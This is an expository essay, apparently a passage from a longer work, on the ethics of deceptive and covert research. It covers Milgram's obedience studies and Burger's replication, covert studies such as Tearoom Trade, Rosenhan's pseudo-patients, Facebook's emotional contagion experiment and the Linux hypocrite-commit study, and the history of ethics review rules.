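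Some participants may have obeyed because they doubted the shocks were real, but others may have reported doubts because they had obeyed. The figures on belief come from the follow-up questionnaire, which participants filled in when they could already have known that the shocks were fake. Someone who had gone to 450 volts had a strong motive to remember having suspected this. The same motive makes the 84% figure less reliable, and critics who distrust that figure should be equally careful with the figures on belief.

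On the day of the experiment, participants gave mixed answers about whether they thought they were harming the learner. In the first version, they rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.4 on average, on a scale that ended at 14 for "extremely painful". But an analysis of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions found that most of the obedient participants said they had continued because they thought the learner was not really being harmed. Both can be true, because the experimenter had told participants that the shocks were painful but would do no permanent damage, and many may have trusted him.

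Milgram's defenders deny that disbelief can explain the results. In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) argue that disbelief fits poorly with how participants behaved, what they reported about their experience, and the many repeats of the experiment. They also write that Milgram's conclusions "still stand" in their Scientific American article, *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. The participants' distress is probably their best evidence, because people who are sure they are watching a performance don't usually tremble and beg to stop.

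Russell has a different defence, which he developed with Robert Gregory. Participants couldn't see the learner, so even those who suspected the shocks were fake couldn't be certain, and by continuing they risked another man's safety. One doubter refused for that reason, saying that "plant or not" he would not take the chance. This defence seems right about the moral choice, and it also fits the participants' stress, since not knowing whether you are hurting someone is unpleasant in itself. But it gives up part of Milgram's original claim, because taking a risk with a stranger when a Yale scientist seems trustworthy is less damning than knowingly torturing him.

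The more that participants doubted the shocks were real, the less the experiment wronged them, but the less it showed about obedience. Milgram's defenders therefore can't use that doubt to excuse the ethics without also weakening the science.

### Burger's redesign

In 2009, Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, published a partial repeat of Milgram's experiment as *Replicating Milgram*. He had obtained permission for it, although American researchers had assumed for decades that no ethics committee would approve anything like the original. Elms (2009), who had been Milgram's research assistant, calls Burger's study the first published attempt at a close replication in the United States in several decades.

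Burger kept the cover story, the confederate, the 30 switches and the four prods, but added safeguards. He screened volunteers with questions about stress and then personal interviews, and turned away anyone who seemed likely to react badly or who knew of Milgram's work. The researchers told participants repeatedly that they could leave at any time and keep their $50. A clinical psychologist ran the sessions and could end them if someone became too distressed. No session went beyond 150 volts, and participants learned about the deception almost as soon as they finished.

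The last change made the others workable, and it came from Milgram's own data. In the version Burger copied, the learner first demands to be let out at 150 volts. Dominic Packer analysed eight of Milgram's versions in 2008 and found that about 37% of those who disobeyed stopped at 150 volts. The next most common stopping point, 315 volts, accounted for about 11%. In the version Burger copied, 33 of Milgram's 40 participants continued past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33, or 79%, reached the end. A researcher who sees what someone does at 150 volts can therefore make a fairly good guess at whether he would go to the end, without making him listen to the learner's screams.

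Burger found that 70% of his participants were willing to go on past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. If 79% of Burger's willing participants had continued to 450 volts, they would have made up about 55% of his sample. That estimate assumes that people around 2006, picked for their resilience and reminded of their right to leave, would have behaved after 150 volts as New Haven men did in the early 1960s. Nobody has tested this assumption, because doing so would require running the part of the experiment that Burger removed.

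Burger's shortcut of stopping at 150 volts also assumes that the learner's demand to be released matters more than the voltage. In Milgram's first version, the learner made no sound until 300 volts and nobody stopped before then, so a cut-off at 150 would have shown 100% obedience and revealed nothing. The shortcut works only because the full experiment had already shown where people make up their minds. Researchers running a new kind of experiment don't know where that point is, and might need to look for it at low stakes before they can stop there.

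Miller, in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)*, finds the 150-volt cut-off convincing but thinks Burger's study captured only half of what Milgram discovered. Milgram reported both that people obeyed and that they were in agony as they did so. Burger ended the procedure before most of the agony would have begun, and had screened out the people most likely to show it. His study can show that people still go along with an experimenter past the first protest, but not how many would continue against their own conscience under real strain.

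Miller also wonders whether Burger needed all the safeguards. The screening excluded well over half of the volunteers, which is expensive and makes the remaining group less like the general public. The cut-off alone might have been enough, but there is no way to tell because Burger did not report how his participants felt during or after the session. Milgram had recorded that in detail.

One of the safeguards also contradicted the script. Burger's participants heard several times that they were free to leave, but those who resisted long enough then heard that they had no other choice. Miller calls the later prods perhaps the most plainly unethical feature of Milgram's original experiments, and is surprised that Burger kept them. According to Griggs and Whitehead, none of Burger's participants continued after the fourth prod, so he could have dropped it without reducing obedience.

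## What harm came from studying people without their knowledge?

Murray's students and Milgram's volunteers at least knew they were in a study. In a covert field study, researchers watch or test people in their ordinary surroundings without telling them. Since these people never agreed to take part, they are all bystanders, even when their behaviour is what the researchers want to measure. Five well-known covert studies between 1954 and 2020 did harm by exposing private facts or risking their exposure, wasting people's work, damaging trust, and using people without their consent. They caused little of the visible agony that Milgram described.

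### Infiltrating a doomsday group

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. They wanted to see what committed people do when events prove them wrong. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the group kept its faith after the flood failed to come and sought converts far more eagerly than before. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with each other or with the facts, and try to relieve it.

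The psychologists admitted that their presence had probably affected such a small group, but said they had stayed as passive as they could. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) contradicts this, using a newly unsealed box of the team's notes from Festinger's own papers. Riecken, whom Martin called "Brother Henry" and the favourite son of God, told a follower that he belonged to two spiritual brotherhoods. Elizabeth Williams, a paid observer, won the group's trust by inventing a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood. Martin took the story as independent confirmation of the prophecy, and was impressed by how many strangers were mysteriously joining her. Williams later faked messages from aliens for a woman in the group whom she disliked.

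The team also took part in the book's famous scene. When no saucer had come by the early hours of 21 December, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, went after him. Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help, and Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began writing a message that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off.

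Kelly goes a little too far in concluding that Riecken drove the whole sequence. Kelly's abstract says Riecken admitted having "precipitated" the climactic events of the study, but in the passage Kelly quotes, Riecken was describing only the scene that broke out in the house after he left. Martin had already produced one explanation that night and might have produced another without him. But the psychologists can't claim to have seen what the group would have done by itself, because one of them was the believer whose faith collapsed and revived at the crucial moment.

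Kelly also argues that the book's main finding is false and that the research team knew it. His evidence about the months before the predicted flood is strong, since much of it comes from the team's own notes, which describe Laughead and others working hard to convert five visiting teenagers. His evidence about what followers believed afterwards is weaker, because much of it consists of later writings that don't mention the prophecy. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a report from the news site The Debrief that not everyone thinks Kelly has completely overturned the older work. The theory of cognitive dissonance does not depend on this one group, because many laboratory experiments also support it.

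The clearest harm may have been to the Laugheads' children, who held no views about flying saucers. Laughead's sister feared that he and his wife were neglecting them and asked for a social worker to visit. A university psychologist went to the house and met Williams, who was helping to look after the children. Williams revealed that she was a researcher, said that senior people at the university supported the study, and told the psychologist to stop investigating. An administrator then told the psychologist to drop the case. We don't know whether the children needed help, but the observers had a strong interest in keeping access to the house. Williams also wrote that she had deliberately won the affection of the youngest child, who could not have known she was there to spy on the family.

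### False patients

David Rosenhan, a psychologist at Stanford, reported in *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (1973) that he and seven other sane people got themselves admitted to 12 psychiatric hospitals. They told the staff they heard voices saying "empty", "hollow" and "thud". According to Rosenhan, they lied about their names and jobs but told the truth about the rest of their lives, and behaved normally once inside. Doctors diagnosed schizophrenia in all but one case and kept them for 7 to 52 days. Some real patients guessed that they were impostors, but the staff did not.

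Rosenhan called the concealment distasteful but necessary. His defence is respectable because patients on a locked ward have little power to complain, and a hospital can prepare for an inspection it knows about. The hospitals lost little directly, mainly some beds and staff time.

A follow-up did less obvious harm. Staff at a teaching hospital doubted that they would make such mistakes, so Rosenhan warned them that one or more false patients would try to get in over the next three months. The staff judged 193 new patients. For 41 of them, at least one staff member was highly confident that the patient was a fake, but Rosenhan had sent nobody. He took this as further evidence that psychiatric diagnosis was unreliable. If his figures are right, people who had come to a hospital for help also fell under suspicion because of an experiment they knew nothing about.

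It is hard to know how far to trust Rosenhan's figures. The journalist Susannah Cahalan found the notes from his own hospital stay and described them in *The Great Pretender* (2019). According to the notes, he said he had put copper pots over his ears to block out the voices and had thought about suicide. A doctor who admitted a man reporting those symptoms did not make the mistake Rosenhan described. Cahalan also found Harry Lando, a participant whom Rosenhan had dropped from the results, and Lando remembered his hospital as a good place. She could identify only Rosenhan and one other person among the eight in the published study, and she suspected that Rosenhan had invented some of the rest.

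She could not prove this, and failing to find six people who used false names more than 40 years earlier is weak evidence that they never existed. But the secrecy that kept the staff from knowing about the study also made it hard for anyone else to check. Rosenhan never published the names of the hospitals, so their doctors could not answer him. Festinger's team also gave false names to the believers they studied. Kelly points out, though, that reporters had already identified the leaders, and that a postcard to any of them might have exposed the book's errors decades ago.

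Unreliable covert research can unfairly harm an institution. Many readers took Rosenhan's paper as proof that psychiatrists could not tell the sane from the insane. Some hospitals of that period treated patients terribly, so distrust of psychiatry may have been fair on other grounds, but the paper was much weaker evidence for it than people thought.

### A list of names

Laud Humphreys, a sociology student in St Louis, studied men who met for anonymous sex in public toilets, and published the results as *Tearoom Trade* in 1970. He served as the lookout, coughing when a police car stopped or a stranger approached, and watched hundreds of sexual acts. He told some of the men that he was a researcher, and they talked to him about their lives. But the men who would talk tended to be better educated, so his sample was skewed.

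To correct this, he noted other men's number plates and got their names and addresses through a contact in the police, according to EBSCO. About a year later he changed his appearance and called at their homes, saying he was interviewing people for a health survey. He asked about their marriages, their jobs and other personal matters. Most of the men were married with children.

Sex between men was a crime in Missouri, and a man who was exposed could have lost his family, his job and his freedom. Humphreys kept the list of names locked away and later destroyed it, and no one is known to have suffered because of it. But a burglary or a court order could still have revealed the names, and the men could do nothing to protect themselves because they did not know the list existed.

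*Controversies surrounding Laud Humphreys' tearoom trade* (Lenza, 2004) defends the study by arguing that it did significant good for the men it described. Humphreys showed that few of them fitted the stereotype of the time and that most led conventional lives, which made it harder to treat them as a public danger. But the study benefited these men as a group while putting at risk the individuals whose names he had written down. One of them might well have supported the research and still refused to let Humphreys trace him.

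The visits to the men's homes are harder to defend than the watching. The men had accepted that a lookout would see them in the toilets, even if they were wrong about his motives. But they had not given him their names, and many had gone to some trouble to keep this part of their lives away from home. Humphreys got better data by linking what the men did in the toilets to their home lives, but that link could ruin them if it were exposed.

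### 689,003 news feeds

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed which posts from friends and pages 689,003 users saw in their news feeds. It left out a share of the posts containing positive words for some users, and a share of those containing negative words for others. For comparison groups, it left out a similar share of posts at random. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were at Cornell University during the study, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

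People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effect was about one word in a thousand. The experiment counted words and did not measure mood, so it can't show that anyone became unhappy. It can't rule this out either, because an average over hundreds of thousands of people would hide a few who did. The researchers had no way to notice if someone who was already depressed felt worse that week.

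According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service, and that nobody outside had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. The paper on the experiment treated acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent. That is hard to take seriously, because hardly anyone reads such policies, and Kashmir Hill reported in Forbes that Facebook added the word "research" to its policy four months after the experiment.

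Kramer said the team had wanted to find out whether seeing friends' good news made people miserable, and admitted that the benefits might not have justified the anxiety the paper caused. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several colleagues gave a stronger defence in *Nature*. They pointed out that Facebook constantly changes its feed and nobody knows how the changes affect people's emotions. They argued that if the company may run a service with unknown emotional risks, it should also be free to measure those risks and publish the results. They worried that the outcry would lead companies to keep their experiments secret.

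Meyer's argument shows that the experiment probably added little to the risks of using Facebook. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about consent, because a company's existing practice of adjusting people's feeds without asking doesn't mean they have agreed to it. Facebook could also have invited many users to join a study of how their feeds affected them, without saying which posts it would hide or when.

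### Flawed patches for Linux

Linux is the operating system that runs most web servers and, as part of Android, most phones. Programmers email proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who check them before they go into the code. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used invented names to send patches, which they called "hypocrite commits", that seemed to fix small bugs but opened the way to security flaws. They planned to warn the maintainers after a patch was approved by email, and to supply a correct one before anyone added the flawed version to Linux.

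According to a message from Lu, which the Linux developer Cook (2021) quotes in his reply, one of the four patches turned out to be valid. The researchers say the three bad ones never got into the code. In terms of outcome harm, the study looks fairly safe. Nobody's computer became less secure, and the researchers drew attention to a real weakness that a spy or criminal could exploit in the same way without admitting it.

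The study did waste the time of maintainers, who already have far more patches to check than they can comfortably manage. One of them reportedly tried to coach the supposed newcomer. In an open letter, which the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman quotes in full (Greg KH, 2021), the researchers apologised for wasting the community's effort. They explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout for the hypocrite patches".

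That would be a good reason not to warn every maintainer, but the researchers could have asked a few of the project's leaders for permission without telling the others. Rosenhan said he did something similar at the first hospital he entered, where the administrator and the chief psychologist knew who he was. Companies also do this when they send their staff fake scam emails to see who clicks. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader compared the Linux study to these tests, and another replied that a senior manager approves them and that employees have usually accepted monitoring as a condition of the job.

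Far more work followed in April 2021, when Aditya Pakki, another member of Lu's group, submitted faulty patches from a separate project. Kroah-Hartman thought the experiment was continuing and told him to stop sending "known-invalid patches". He then banned the whole university from contributing to Linux. The researchers insisted that Pakki had been trying to fix real bugs, which was apparently true. But after the earlier study, maintainers could no longer tell the group's honest mistakes from another test.

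Linux developers then reviewed 435 earlier contributions from the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The Linux Foundation's technical board thanked 85 people for helping. The reviewers found that 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing, so the effort was not all wasted. Some LWN readers blamed Kroah-Hartman for much of the extra work, and he did act before he knew the facts. But he was responsible for software that billions of people use, and he had just learned that people at this university had lied to his colleagues about their code.

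### Why ethics review stopped neither study

Festinger and Humphreys worked before ethics committees were common. By 2012 both Cornell and Minnesota had one, but neither committee reviewed the experiment as a study of people before it began.

Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, the main American regulation on research with human subjects. Guillory and Hancock had helped design the study, but Cornell's committee decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The paper's editor, Susan Fiske, had a different impression. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* reproduces an email in which she wrote that the researchers had told her their university's committee had approved the study, on the grounds that Facebook filters feeds all the time. She added that the committee had treated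 the results as an existing set of data.

University researchers may have helped plan an experiment even if its data already exist when their university reviews the work. Cornell reasoned that the company had dealt with the participants and the academics only with the results, which left the participants out of consideration. After the public outcry, PNAS, the journal that published the paper, raised the problem of consent in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. The editors let the paper stand but said the data collection might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out, according to Retraction Watch, which tracks problems in scientific papers.

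In the Linux case, the university's committee heard about the experiment only after it was over. When someone on Twitter asked in November 2020 whether the researchers had sought ethical approval, Lu answered, "No, we did not", and called the work a regular bug-patching process. Linderud and Torres-Arias quote this exchange in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a complaint they and two colleagues sent to the conference that had accepted the researchers' paper. According to *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), the conference's reviewers advised the researchers to contact the committee, which decided that the study was not research on human subjects.

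The decision has a basis in the wording of the federal rules, though it sounds absurd. The rules define a human subject as a living person *about whom* a researcher obtains information. Wu and Lu said they were studying the Linux project's process for handling patches, not the individuals involved. On a literal reading, a maintainer who approved a flawed patch revealed information only about the process.

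The distinction between studying the process and studying people is weak, because the process consists of people reading emails and deciding whether to trust them. The researchers seem to have recognised this later. When Linux developers asked to see the three bad patches, the researchers wrote in an open letter that publishing them would reveal which maintainers had replied, and that they were seeking those maintainers' consent first. They were right to protect the maintainers from embarrassment, but the need to do so shows that the study had produced information about them.

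The conference did not catch the problem either. Four reviewers gave the paper scores that placed it in the top 5% of submissions, according to *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper* (Corbet, 2021). Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew it the following April, saying they had studied the Linux community without appropriate consent and approval. By then the committee's decision had given the study a kind of clearance it didn't deserve, because the committee had said only that certain rules did not apply. Nobody with authority had taken responsibility for deciding whether the experiment was acceptable.

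### Harm without distress

Milgram could defend himself by asking his participants how they felt. A similar survey would have found very little wrong in most of these studies, because exposure and wasted work can be serious without upsetting anyone at the time. A man whom Humphreys interviewed about his health had an ordinary conversation, while a list that could have sent the man to prison sat in a locked box. Facebook's users noticed nothing. A maintainer who spent an hour on a deceptive patch probably felt much as he did about any other patch.

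Damage to trust, unlike other harms, usually begins when people find out they were studied. This gives researchers an awkward incentive to keep quiet, since a team that never publishes or confesses can avoid most of the damage. Milgram's participants felt better once they were told that nobody had received a shock, but people in a covert study may not be upset until they are debriefed. Humphreys could hardly have written to the men he had traced, because a wife might have opened the letter. If researchers can foresee that they will never be able to tell people the truth safely, they have a strong reason not to start the study.

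People can also object to having been used even if they lost nothing. This wrong occurs as soon as the study begins, whatever the researchers find and even if no one discovers what they did. It resembles the process harm of manipulation, although a covert study need not manipulate anyone. Reddit users made a similar complaint in 2025 about a University of Zurich experiment in which researchers posted AI-written comments to try to change their minds.

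One LWN reader dismissed this objection, arguing that if sending a bad patch counts as experimenting on humans, then so does a shop varying its prices to see what sells. René Mayrhofer, one of the four people who complained to the conference, replied that universities must meet a higher standard than businesses, and that wasting people's time without their consent is also a harm. The reader was right that much covert research does only slight harm, and a study that counts how many passers-by hold a door open hardly needs their permission. The Linux study was worse because maintainers check patches to keep Linux secure, and the researchers used that work, without asking, to find out how easily someone could defeat it.

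## Which safeguards did these studies lead to?

Many researchers learn that scandals, including some in psychology, led to the rules they work under. The CITI Program, a training course that many American ethics committees use, opens with the statement that scandals in both medical and social research drove the federal regulations. The historian Schrag (2009), in *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, quotes this statement and argues that the government's own files don't support it. The psychology studies mainly affected the code that psychologists write for themselves, while the laws came from medicine. Murray's confrontations were probably too little known to have influenced either.

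### Psychologists' first code

The American Psychological Association (APA) published its first ethics code in 1953, and no single scandal prompted it. A committee under Nicholas Hobbs wrote to members asking them to describe ethical problems they had faced, then based the rules on their answers.

The code already barred a psychologist from withholding information from participants, or giving them false information, unless he judged that the research problem clearly required it. He could expose them to emotional stress only if the problem was important and he had no other way to investigate it, and he had to be ready to remove any harmful after-effects.

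So the profession had a rule about deception eight years before Milgram's first session. The rule did not stop him, because it left the judgement to the psychologist who wanted to run the study and did not require anyone else to agree.

### Review before a study starts

The idea that someone besides the researcher should have to approve a study came from hospitals. Between 1947 and 1966 the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, grew from $8 million to more than $1 billion, and doctors increasingly tested drugs and surgery on people instead of only observing them. In 1963 a cancer researcher funded by the NIH injected cancer cells into 22 patients at a Brooklyn hospital without telling them what the cells were. Another researcher fed hepatitis viruses to children at a school for the mentally disabled. Henry Beecher, a Harvard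 medical professor, described these two cases and twenty others in a famous 1966 article.

By then the NIH was already working on a remedy. Its own research hospital had required a committee to approve risky studies since 1953. In February 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, extended the arrangement to everyone who received research grants from the Public Health Service, the NIH's parent body. Researchers could receive a grant only if colleagues at their institution had first reviewed how the study would protect its participants. The reviewers also had to judge the study's potential medical benefits, which suggests that officials had given little thought to psychology.

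Ten months later, the Public Health Service announced that the policy also covered the behavioural and social sciences. Schrag traces this partly to Congressman Cornelius Gallagher, who held hearings in 1965 about invasions of privacy. He was particularly worried about personality tests for government employees and job applicants. James Shannon, the director of the NIH, had a similar concern, and later said that a scientist who asks an insecure person about sex causes more trouble than one with a needle. Milgram's first paper had been in print for three years by the time of the announcement, but the officials in Schrag's account were worried about intrusive questions rather than fake shocks.

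### How psychologists kept deception

Also in 1966, the APA's board appointed a committee to write new standards for research. Blanck (1991) says Milgram's experiments, Humphreys's *Tearoom Trade* and the Stanford prison experiment were central to a vigorous debate about deceiving participants. Milgram's work was well known when the committee started, and the other two studies appeared while it was deliberating. Psychologists also had a practical reason to act, since with credible rules of their own they could argue that they didn't need the government's. We can't tell from the dates whether this reason mattered more than the debate about deception.

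The committee published ten principles in 1973. It described openness and honesty as essential, but allowed researchers to deceive participants when the method required it. Afterwards, researchers had to make sure participants understood the reasons for the deception and repair the relationship with them.

In *The Science of Ethics* (2010), a history of this decision, sociologist Laura Stark examines how the APA came to accept deception as a research method, according to Wesleyan University's *Stark Published in Behavioral Sciences Journal*. Stark also studied the APA's 1960s surveys of ethical practice (Drake, 2010).

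Critics such as Baumrind thought that an experimenter could easily injure someone who had come to the laboratory trusting him. Psychologists who wanted to keep deception argued that participants were sturdier than that, and Stark's subtitle refers to their picture of the participant as "the resilient self". They reasoned that people cope with lies, failures and embarrassment all the time, so an adult who has a bad half-hour in a laboratory and then hears the truth should recover from that too. They thought a ban would prevent very little harm and block a great deal of useful research.

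The resilience argument is plausible for most people and most experiments, but most people's resilience doesn't protect the few who fare badly. Resilience also reduces only outcome harm, since even a perfectly resilient person can object to having been deceived.

The argument also made debriefing much more important. If people recover because they learn the truth, a researcher who explains the deception late or badly no longer has a justification for it.

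### Tuskegee and the law

In July 1972 the reporter Jean Heller revealed that the Public Health Service had watched syphilis progress in 399 Black men in Alabama for forty years without treating them. Researchers did not tell the men they had the disease, or offer them penicillin when it proved to be a cure. According to *Regulating Human Research*, they even prevented some of the men from getting treatment elsewhere. The book attributes the National Research Act of 1974 to public outrage over this Tuskegee study and similar abuses.

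The US Public Health Service began requiring other people's research to pass an ethical review in 1966, but it kept running the Tuskegee syphilis study itself. Officials at its parent department, Health, Education, and Welfare, feared that Congress would give control of human experiments to a new, independent agency, so they rushed out formal regulations on 30 May 1974. Congress passed the National Research Act a few weeks later. Institutions that wanted the department's research money now had to have an ethics committee.

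The Senate hearings behind the Act were mostly about drugs, surgery and sterilisation. The only non-medical research senators investigated was behavioural experiments, such as B. F. Skinner's work on changing behaviour through rewards and punishments. They worried especially that researchers in prisons and mental hospitals might pass such experiments off as treatment. Milgram's experiments may have influenced how some senators thought about psychologists, but they were not the abuse the senators set out to correct.

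Even so, the Act covered psychology through the phrase "biomedical and behavioral research". Congress never defined "behavioral", as Schrag complained in an interview for IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill*. The department's regulations went further than the Act and applied to all research on people that the department funded.

The Act also set up a national commission, whose best-known publication is the Belmont Report of 1979. The report opens with the medical experiments of the Second World War and the Nuremberg trials, and refers to Tuskegee, as Seligson (2008) points out. It sets out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice.

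The Belmont Report allows researchers to tell participants less than the whole truth if the research truly requires it, if they hide no risks that are more than minimal, and if they have an adequate plan for debriefing people where appropriate. Milgram would have failed the second condition, because he did not warn later participants about the extreme tension he had seen in his early trials.

### Were rules for medicine right for social research?

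Schrag argues that officials applied medical safeguards to the social sciences without finding out whether those safeguards were needed. The officials discussed social research repeatedly, so the decision was deliberate. But most of them had trained in medicine, and they relied on hypothetical cases.

He has good evidence for this. The national commission's staff sociologist told the commissioners that they were extending the regulations to kinds of research they had not looked at. The commission's survey of 2,039 projects found three in which a breach of confidentiality had harmed or embarrassed anyone. Harmful effects were reported in four of the 729 behavioural projects. In 1979, health officials who wanted committees to review surveys and observation warned that leaks could ruin people's jobs and families, but they cited no cases.

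The 1981 regulations exempted interviews and surveys unless the answers identified people, could lead to their prosecution or to a loss of money or work, and dealt with sensitive subjects such as sexual behaviour. Humphreys's study met all three conditions, and his list of names was exactly the danger the officials had described. They may have had him in mind, but they didn't cite him, and their memos don't show that anyone wrote the rule because of him.

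Charles McCarthy, the official in charge of those regulations, could find only one precedent for regulating social research, a letter about personality tests that Gallagher and other congressmen had written fifteen years earlier. He said that few abuses had been documented because the policy was working. He had no evidence for this, though the commission's survey can't rule it out, because it covered institutions that already had committees. He also told the incoming Reagan administration that the new rules were less strict than the old ones, and later admitted that they only looked that way. Their misleading title, "Diminished Regulations for the Protection of Human Subjects", helped get them approved, even though the rules were about treating research participants honestly.

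In 1991 more than a dozen federal agencies adopted a shared version of the 1981 rules, known as the Common Rule. It dropped the condition about sensitive topics and added damage to a person's reputation as a reason for review, so committees again had to review much of the research that the 1981 rules had exempted.

Stark gives the psychology studies no bigger role than Schrag does, but she argues that the system was meant to regulate social and behavioural researchers from the start. The announcement of December 1966 supports her, but Dael Wolfle, who helped write the original recommendation, said that he and his colleagues had certainly not intended to cover surveys and questionnaires. The two historians disagree less than they seem to, because officials can deliberately include a field they know little about.

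Schrag's criticism is strongest for interviews, surveys and observation, and much weaker for experiments that deceive people. Even some of the strongest opponents of the ethics review system thought that it should be used for such experiments. Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's ethics committee, was one of the leading opponents of the regulations in 1979. He wanted to exempt research on competent adults if it involved no deceit, no intrusion on the person and no withholding of resources that people needed or were used to. Twelve scholarly and educational associations backed this formula, under which a committee would still have reviewed Milgram's experiments.

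### What the rules now say about deception

Psychologists in the United States can face two sets of rules, the APA's code and the Common Rule.

The APA's standard 8.07 has three parts:

- Psychologists may not deceive participants unless they have determined that the study's significant scientific, educational or applied value justifies it, and that no effective method without deception is feasible.
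- They may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.
- They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the person finishes taking part and at the latest when data collection ends. Participants may then withdraw their data.

Milgram's experiment would break the second part, but the third is surprisingly lenient. If a committee accepted that telling people earlier would have spoiled the later sessions, Milgram could have waited about nine months to tell his first participants the truth and still met the deadline.

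Standard 8.08, on debriefing, requires psychologists to promptly give participants a chance to learn about the study's nature, results and conclusions, and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. If they have good scientific or humane reasons to delay or withhold the information, they must take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. If they learn that the study has hurt someone, they must take reasonable steps to minimise the harm. The 1982 wording that Athabasca University reproduces was stricter because it required researchers who withheld information to ensure that no damage followed. The APA may have softened this requirement because nobody can guarantee that outcome.

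The APA is rewriting the whole code. A draft, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), forbids all deception where pain or severe distress is foreseeable, so a psychologist could no longer warn participants about the distress while deceiving them about something else. But the draft drops the requirement that the study's value justify the deception. Read literally, it would allow deception in a trivial study that couldn't be done honestly. The revision was still under way in August 2026, when the task force was due to discuss the draft at the association's convention, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

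The Common Rule approaches deception through consent. HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires researchers to explain the purposes of a study to each participant beforehand. A researcher with a cover story can't do that truthfully, so the ethics committee has to agree to alter the consent procedure or waive it altogether. It may do so only if all of these conditions hold:

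- The study involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration.
- If they use information or biological samples that identify people, they could not practicably do the study without the identifying details. COGR's *Summary of Changes to the Common Rule*, a guide from an association of research universities, sets out this condition.
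- The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give participants additional relevant information afterwards.

The first condition is stricter than the APA's standard. A study that causes moderate distress might satisfy the APA, but if the distress exceeds that of daily life, the committee can't use this provision to let the researchers hide the study's purpose. The fourth condition is hard to apply. If people have a right not to be misled, no deceptive study could meet it, so committees that approve such studies must assume that people have no such right or that a small deception doesn't infringe it. The last condition is the closest the Common Rule comes to requiring a debriefing, but it depends on what the committee thinks is appropriate.

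HHS issued the latest revision of the Common Rule in January 2017 (AmeriCorps, 2022), and it took effect in 2018. *Vexed Again* (2021) criticises the responsible officials for again focusing mostly on medicine, and for lacking both expertise in the social sciences and concern about them. However, one new provision fits psychology well. It exempts "benign behavioral interventions" from ordinary review, and HHS's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles in a noisy room and dividing a small sum of money with someone else.

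To qualify, the intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must be unlikely to do significant lasting harm, and the researcher must have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Participants must be adults who agree beforehand, and the researcher may collect only their spoken or written answers or recordings of them. Unless the data are anonymous or would be harmless if disclosed, a committee must check how the researcher will protect participants' privacy.

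A deceptive study qualifies only if participants are first told that they will be unaware of, or misled about, its nature or purposes, and agree to take part. Researchers call this authorised deception. Unlike Milgram's volunteers, these participants know that they may be deceived, though not how.

HHS (2017) published an advisory committee's guide to applying the exemption. The committee takes "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. It would exempt a study in which researchers tell restaurant customers that some aspects of the study will be revealed later, then compare diners who see a suggested service charge with diners who don't. It would not exempt a study in which students use a simulated dating app and a member of the research team, posing as a possible date, turns each of them down. The students would have agreed to be misled, but many would probably still feel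 ashamed and humiliated, both during the study and when they learned the truth.

The committee was less careful with another example, in which students work on a word puzzle that has no solution. It accepted the study without asking whether letting them think the puzzle had one counts as deception. It also says only that researchers "should consider" debriefing participants after a deceptive study.

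### Who can stop a study?

These rules all cover decisions made before or after a study, but the Stanford prison experiment went wrong while it was running. In August 1971, the Stanford psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison in a university basement and randomly assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners. He planned to run it for two weeks. Guards humiliated the prisoners and disturbed their sleep, and within days Zimbardo had released several prisoners who were in acute distress.

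Zimbardo led the research and also played the prison's superintendent. When one prisoner wanted to leave, Zimbardo responded as superintendent and offered him easier treatment if he would inform on the others. The man went back and told the other prisoners that nobody could get out. A student on the research team acted as warden and pressed a reluctant guard to be tougher. The consent form said that participants could leave for medical reasons or for other reasons Zimbardo considered appropriate, so a volunteer who wanted to quit had to ask the man running the prison.

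Zimbardo ended the Stanford prison experiment after six days, when Christina Maslach, a psychologist he was dating, saw what was happening and objected. He later acknowledged that he should not have been both lead researcher and prison superintendent. Stanford's ethics committee had approved the plan, but that approval did not protect participants once the study became worse than the plan described.

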